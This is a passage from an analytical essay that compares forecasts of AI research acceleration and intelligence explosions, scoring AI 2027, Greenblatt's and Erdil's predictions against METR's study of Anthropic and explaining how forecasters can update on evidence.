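One critic objected that much of AI research consists of finding a measure worth improving and the data to improve it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also describes a study he funded of public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining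 than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering and synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can measure progress in AI. It is a weaker argument about how fast AI will progress, because checking a training method, unlike checking a proof, may take an expensive experiment. The data study also covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show that automated researchers could collect the data AI needs to learn other professions.

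Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR mostly confirmed what company staff had already been reporting, and that people who changed their minds sharply should have done so months earlier. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date. He advises having a plan that works whether or not it arrives in 2027.

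Erdil gives the longest forecast of the four in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo. His main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI companies have fixed computing power and, apart from synthetic data, roughly fixed data. Better AI uses these resources more efficiently to improve AI again, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. Ten years of progress might then take six months.

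Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence for it is too weak. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Historical estimates of returns to research effort have wide ranges, which supports Erdil's caution. METR's study of Anthropic didn't test what happens when resources are fixed, because Anthropic's computing power was growing.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that synthetic data works well where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding, but argues that AI will probably need new methods to learn efficiently from few examples. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes work by Imas and Garicano, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. That alone doesn't rule out an intelligence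 explosion, since extra research effort could outpace the growing difficulty.

If Erdil's two milestones are treated as roughly the same event, he gives it about a 10% chance per year until 2029 and about 4% per year from then until 2040. The higher early chance makes sense if the feedback loop could start soon and AI would otherwise have to improve through slower growth in chips and data. His forecast is now earlier than it was in 2025, when he told Patel that AI able to do literally everything a remote worker can do would arrive around 2045.

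For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. So even he expects rapid progress. He and Kokotajlo agreed that a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is high enough to require serious preparation.

### What working inside a company adds

Company staff can use models months before outsiders know they exist, and can watch them fail at real work. This advantage may grow. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models for internal use once they can do AI research, and a fifth expected a public release.

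Ryan Greenblatt's forecast shows that even a well-informed outsider can underestimate AI's speedup. He expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, well below METR's central estimate of about 2. Zvi notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Anthropic's published estimate was closer to METR's than Greenblatt's was, although the comparison isn't exact because METR used a baseline from before 2026 and its plausible range includes 1.3.

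Staff are also self-selected. Interviewees said that people who believe strongly in rapid AI progress are more likely to leave academia for a leading company, so some of their optimism predates any inside information. More sceptical interviewees added that companies have to impress investors. But companies don't always exaggerate. METR found that Anthropic's August report had understated its acceleration.

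Staff can also mistake their own productivity for faster progress. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster when it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. AI has improved greatly since then, but the result shows people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. At Anthropic, staff estimated a twelvefold gain in productivity while the measured pace of progress only doubled.

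Forecasters can also err by assuming that the rest of the world will soon look like their own company. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei says this happened at Anthropic but concedes that it hadn't yet happened everywhere. Zvi considers the prediction clearly wrong.

Greenblatt's forecasts look more accurate on what AI can do by itself. He doubted that it would complete most two-week engineering tasks by June 2026, and in October OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete most two-to-four-hour research tasks alone. So far, reports from inside the companies have been a better guide to how fast research is speeding up than to when AI will be able to do research alone.

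## How to judge which approach deserves more credence

Superhuman AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say which forecast was best. But some forecasters also made predictions about the years before it, and we can compare those with what has happened so far. AI 2027 has the most detailed record of this kind.

### How AI 2027 has fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at 65% of the scenario's pace. They scored each quantity by dividing how fast it had changed by how fast it changed in the scenario. They then combined the scores by category because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which they considered a weaker indicator of the pace of AI progress than measures of ability.

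| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, in mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

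The SWE-bench score rose by only a fifth of the predicted amount. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which other forecasters made similar mistakes. Respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. Their forecast for the leading AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure.

Two other scores caused confusion. The blog Second Thoughts reported that uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted and revenue 80%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that both descriptions were wrong. The 17% refers to how fast uplift had grown, not to its level, and it is low mainly because they had set the starting point too high. They had written the scenario before METR's 2025 experiment, in which AI slowed programmers down. Lifland's reply also calls progress "17% slower", which would be a much better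 score.

A wrong starting point can greatly distort how a forecast is judged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scenario starts with AI making research 10% faster and predicts 22% a year later, but the speedup actually starts at zero and reaches 12%. It has grown by the predicted 12 percentage points, but someone who measures from the assumed 10% will find growth of only 2 points, or about 17% of the predicted pace.

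The 80% figure was an average of revenue and valuation. Valuation was at 44% of the predicted pace, so revenue must have been at about 116%. A few months later, revenue was further ahead of the scenario and valuation was roughly on schedule.

The August estimate of 70–90% isn't fully comparable, because the AI Futures Project changed its method. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had gone well. The largest error in the new assessment was in the prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion, which didn't change in the chosen survey.

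Uplift, AI 2027's worst category in February, was ahead of the scenario's schedule by November, based on METR's study of Anthropic. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which would make overall progress about 1.45 times as fast if computing power provides half of all progress. Lifland and colleagues inferred a figure of 1.7 for overall progress from METR's central estimates. AI's contribution probably did grow quickly, but part of the change may come from the measurement, because the February figure was the forecasters' own educated guess and the November one came from METR.

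### Greenblatt's intermediate predictions

In Greenblatt's timetable for Anthropic's forecast, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September. Anthropic's staff reported gains well ahead of this timetable, fourfold in coding in April and twelvefold in their work in the autumn. But the trade-offs that OpenAI's researchers said they would accept imply a gain of only about 1.3 times over an older model, which already helped them.

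The predictions about task length are easier to check. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt proposed halving METR's 50% horizon to estimate the length of engineering task that AI usually completes inside a company. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use from late February, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Half of that is at least eight hours, or a working day, which matches the timetable's requirement for March.

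The June entry required two weeks, or a METR horizon of about 160 hours. In November, Benjamin Todd's estimate, which Naam reproduces, was only 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models. By this measure, progress matched the timetable in March but was more than five months behind it by November.

Greenblatt's conversion may also be too generous. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so they hadn't clearly reached even the March entry. OpenAI is a different company, but its tasks are closer than METR's to the work he was trying to predict.

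His own forecast did better on autonomy and worse on benchmarks. He expected horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026, but Mythos reached both in the spring, more than half a year early. His 6% probability of powerful AI by early 2027 is still untested because he gave Anthropic until the start of July 2027.

### How short the record is

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, What 2026 looks like, correctly anticipated popular chatbots and models that work through problems in writing, more than a year before ChatGPT. It overestimated how effective propaganda would be, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged. It also underestimated how fast training would become cheaper. In the story, the cost of training a model as capable as a given 2020 design falls 100-fold by 2025, but algorithms that improve threefold a year would alone cut it about 240-fold. He had built on Cotra's projections,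 which underestimated algorithmic progress. Nobody set rules in advance for scoring the story, so its reputation depends on which of its predictions readers chose to compare with events.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made another set of predictions in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a durable lead, since the best Chinese models were only three to six months behind. The scorecard also finds AI revenue well below his projection and leaves open his forecast of general AI by 2027.

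The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Its team graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But these forecasts looked only twelve months ahead, which is much easier than predicting when superhuman AI will arrive. The earliest AI 2027 results have the same problem. A commenter in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* pointed out that correct predictions for mid-2025 deserve little credit if they were made in early 2025.

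The longer-range cases also overlap. Kokotajlo worked on two of the scenarios, and Greenblatt took the stages of his timetable from one of them. Cotra, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt provide at most four separate cases. Even if three of the four had been right, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of such forecasters would run from 19% to 99%. The record so far is enough to rule out particular assumptions, but not to tell which method better predicts when superhuman AI will arrive.

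### Tests for any forecast

Because these forecasts have such a short track record, readers have to judge them mainly by their methods. For example, readers can check whether a conditional forecast, such as AI 2027's takeoff calculation, includes a probability for its starting condition, since it gives no overall date without one.

A stated probability also determines how much credence a forecaster should lose for being wrong. Greenblatt interpreted Anthropic's forecast as a 50% chance that powerful AI would arrive by the predicted date, and gave 6% himself. If it doesn't arrive by then, the odds should shift towards Greenblatt by a factor of less than two (94% against 50%). If it does, they should shift towards Anthropic by a factor of more than eight (50% against 6%). One miss is only weak evidence against a forecaster who said 50%, but it would be strong evidence against one who said 95%.

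It also helps to change one assumed input and see how far the date moves. Li and colleagues show how much can depend on the returns to research effort, r. They use a range of values that matches one published estimate and start from the point where AI does all the research. On these assumptions, there is a 26% chance that r is too low for an explosion. If one does occur, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. In total, there is a 37% chance that no explosion happens within five years, whereas a forecast using only the central value of r would predict one in less than a year and a half.

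Good forecasts include predictions that could prove wrong long before the milestone. Lifland and Kokotajlo listed several for the end of 2026, including annualized revenue of $55 billion for the leading company and an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. The time horizon prediction shows why a forecaster has to commit to a prediction in advance. It came from their old timelines model, while their newer model, adjusted to match the scenario's pace, gave a horizon of about a year by the same date. They had a similar problem when scoring their predictions for 2025. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the old model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

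A trend is useful only if the measured quantity resembles the work that matters. Naam calculates that time horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those for real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Revenue partly avoids this problem because customers pay for results, and Kokotajlo considers it closely related to AI's real-world abilities. The Second Thoughts blogger replied that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, about $60 billion a year in spring 2026, was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but low for one as capable as its benchmark scores suggest. Revenue is probably the better guide to AI's economic usefulness, but it is weak evidence of whether AI can choose good experiments, which a SAR has to do.

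Finally, readers can compare how far each forecast extrapolates with how much data it extrapolates from. METR's time horizons have doubled at least 13 times since 2019, and getting from 16 hours to a 2,000-hour work-year would take another seven doublings. Kokotajlo's uplift forecast needs just over four doublings, but the staff surveys behind it cover fewer than four. There are no observations of the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence.

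### Updating on a surprise

When an unexpected result arrives, a forecaster can calculate how much to change their mind. Suppose that model A gave a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one METR reported, and model B gave 25%. Beforehand, the forecaster thought A four times as likely to be right as B, which means 80% for A and 20% for B. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how well each model predicted the result:

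odds of B to A = (20/80) × (25/4) = 1.56

B's probability is now 1.56/2.56, or about 61%. The model that the forecaster had mostly dismissed has become the favourite.

This calculation assumes that the acceleration really happened. In practice the forecaster has only a report of it, which could be wrong. Let k be how many times likelier such a report is if the acceleration is real than if it isn't. The odds are then

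odds of B to A = (20/80) × (0.25k + 0.75)/(0.04k + 0.96)

| k | Probability of model B |
|---|---|
| 1 (the report is worthless) | 20% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 34 | 50% |
| The acceleration is certain | 61% |

A report with a k of 10, which most people would call strong evidence, still leaves A more likely than B. If A is right, large accelerations are so rare that about 70% of such reports would be false alarms. B becomes more likely only if k is above 34.

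Nobody can calculate k for METR's study from public information, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thought the report was "missing too much", and Cotra, who takes the risk very seriously, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The AI Futures Project's August model was in A's position, with less than 4%, so its developers were right to lose confidence in it, but how much they should have lost depends on k, which they had to guess.

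The update also favours every other model that gave the result a 25% probability, regardless of the mechanism behind it. In one such model, the acceleration might come from a new training method, and in another from AI improving itself. METR's report supports both equally, but they have very different implications for 2028.

### Why a few data points can't reveal an explosion

To tell those two models apart, a forecaster needs to know whether progress is still accelerating or has settled at a faster steady rate. METR found the first sign of a change. According to a chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. Two straight lines fit the index well, but the second could either continue for years or be the start of a curve that keeps getting steeper.

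Li and colleagues calculated how much data an observer would need to tell exponential growth from growth that is heading for an explosion. In their model, improvements to AI software arrive at random times. The average wait between them stays the same if growth is exponential and shrinks with each improvement if growth is heading for an explosion. The observer sees the exact time of every improvement and must keep the chance of error to at most 5% either way.

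The difficulty is that single waits vary enormously. With the central estimates of returns to research, an improvement of 10% shortens the next wait by less than 4% on average, while the wait itself can easily be half or double its average. The effect does accumulate, since after ten improvements the average wait is 31% shorter. For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

n = 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

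Here h is the size of each improvement and ε is the feedback exponent from the section on theoretical models. The table is based on ε = 0.39 and software efficiency that initially doubles every 4.5 months. The fourth column follows from the same assumptions.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to observe them | Pace of progress by then | Average time left before the explosion |
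|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times the initial pace | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | About 90 times | 0.3 months |

If progress comes in many small steps, an observer can recognise an intelligence explosion while most of its duration is still ahead, but if progress depends on a few breakthroughs, the observer will be sure only when the explosion is nearly over.

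Real observers know less than this one, who knows the initial rate, how much each improvement speeds up the next, and that any acceleration began with the first observation. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that an observer who doesn't know the initial rate needs to see about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the strength of the feedback is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough, because very weak feedback looks just like steady growth. Outsiders also see only a few model releases a year, not individual improvements. Each release combines many improvements into one noisy score, which can't provide more information than seeing the improvements separately.

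The calculation assumes that someone looks only at the timing of progress. METR could also look at what caused the progress, such as which advances came from AI and how much research work the staff delegated to it. In principle, such evidence can reveal a feedback loop long before the shape of the curve does, which is a good reason to publish more of it.

### Trends first, mechanisms later?

Bottom-up forecasts can fail when the cause of a trend changes. *METR Time Horizons* shows that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. AI companies had found a new way to train models, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier scores.

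Top-down forecasts can allow for such changes by assuming a mechanism, such as AI speeding up AI research. AI 2027 did this and predicted a noticeable acceleration by the end of 2026, while many trend-based forecasters expected little or none. If METR is right, this prediction is a success for the method.

But an assumed mechanism can fit almost any date. If AI 2027's steps started from the actual level of AI in October 2025 and proceeded at the scenario's own speed, they would lead to what Anthropic calls "powerful AI" in January 2028. Greenblatt compressed the steps to reach March 2027, and doubling their length would give April 2030. All three versions have the same mechanism and order of events, so only measurements of speed can help choose between them.

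One compromise is to trust trends for the near term and mechanisms after that, as AI 2027 roughly does. Some readers stop believing the scenario at the point where it switches from trends to mechanisms. A commenter on *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* found most of the earlier story plausible but rejected the step to Agent-2, an AI that is nearly as good as the top human experts at research engineering and triples the pace of algorithmic progress.

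The record gives some support to the first half of the compromise. Greenblatt's trend forecast was more than half a year too slow over 13 months. AI 2027's forecast was too fast, as actual progress ran at 65% to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on the scoring. These errors matter to anyone planning around 2027, but they are small compared with the decades that separate forecasts of superhuman AI.

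The choice of approach also makes little difference in the near term. In November, Lifland and colleagues' straight-line extrapolation of research taste and their model with feedback gave SAR dates five to seven months apart, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either date. After SAR, the two methods diverge widely, because the extrapolation gives steady progress while the model with feedback gives an explosion.

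Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower, more complicated progress make similar predictions until AI is already very powerful. Lifland replied that there would be earlier evidence, but it would need careful interpretation. To the extent that the two sides predict the same things for the next year, a good record over that year can't show which side is right about later years.

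There is also no clear date for switching from one method to the other. METR's results suggest that AI is already contributing to the trend at Anthropic, so extrapolating that trend also extrapolates some feedback. A more cautious rule would be to extend a trend for about as long as it has held under present conditions. For Anthropic's faster growth, that is a little over a year, which reaches roughly the end of 2027. Beyond that, it is a mistake to rely on a single mechanism. Feedback from automated research could speed progress up, while shortages of chips or data could slow it down. A forecaster should give each a probability and state in advance what result would change that probability.
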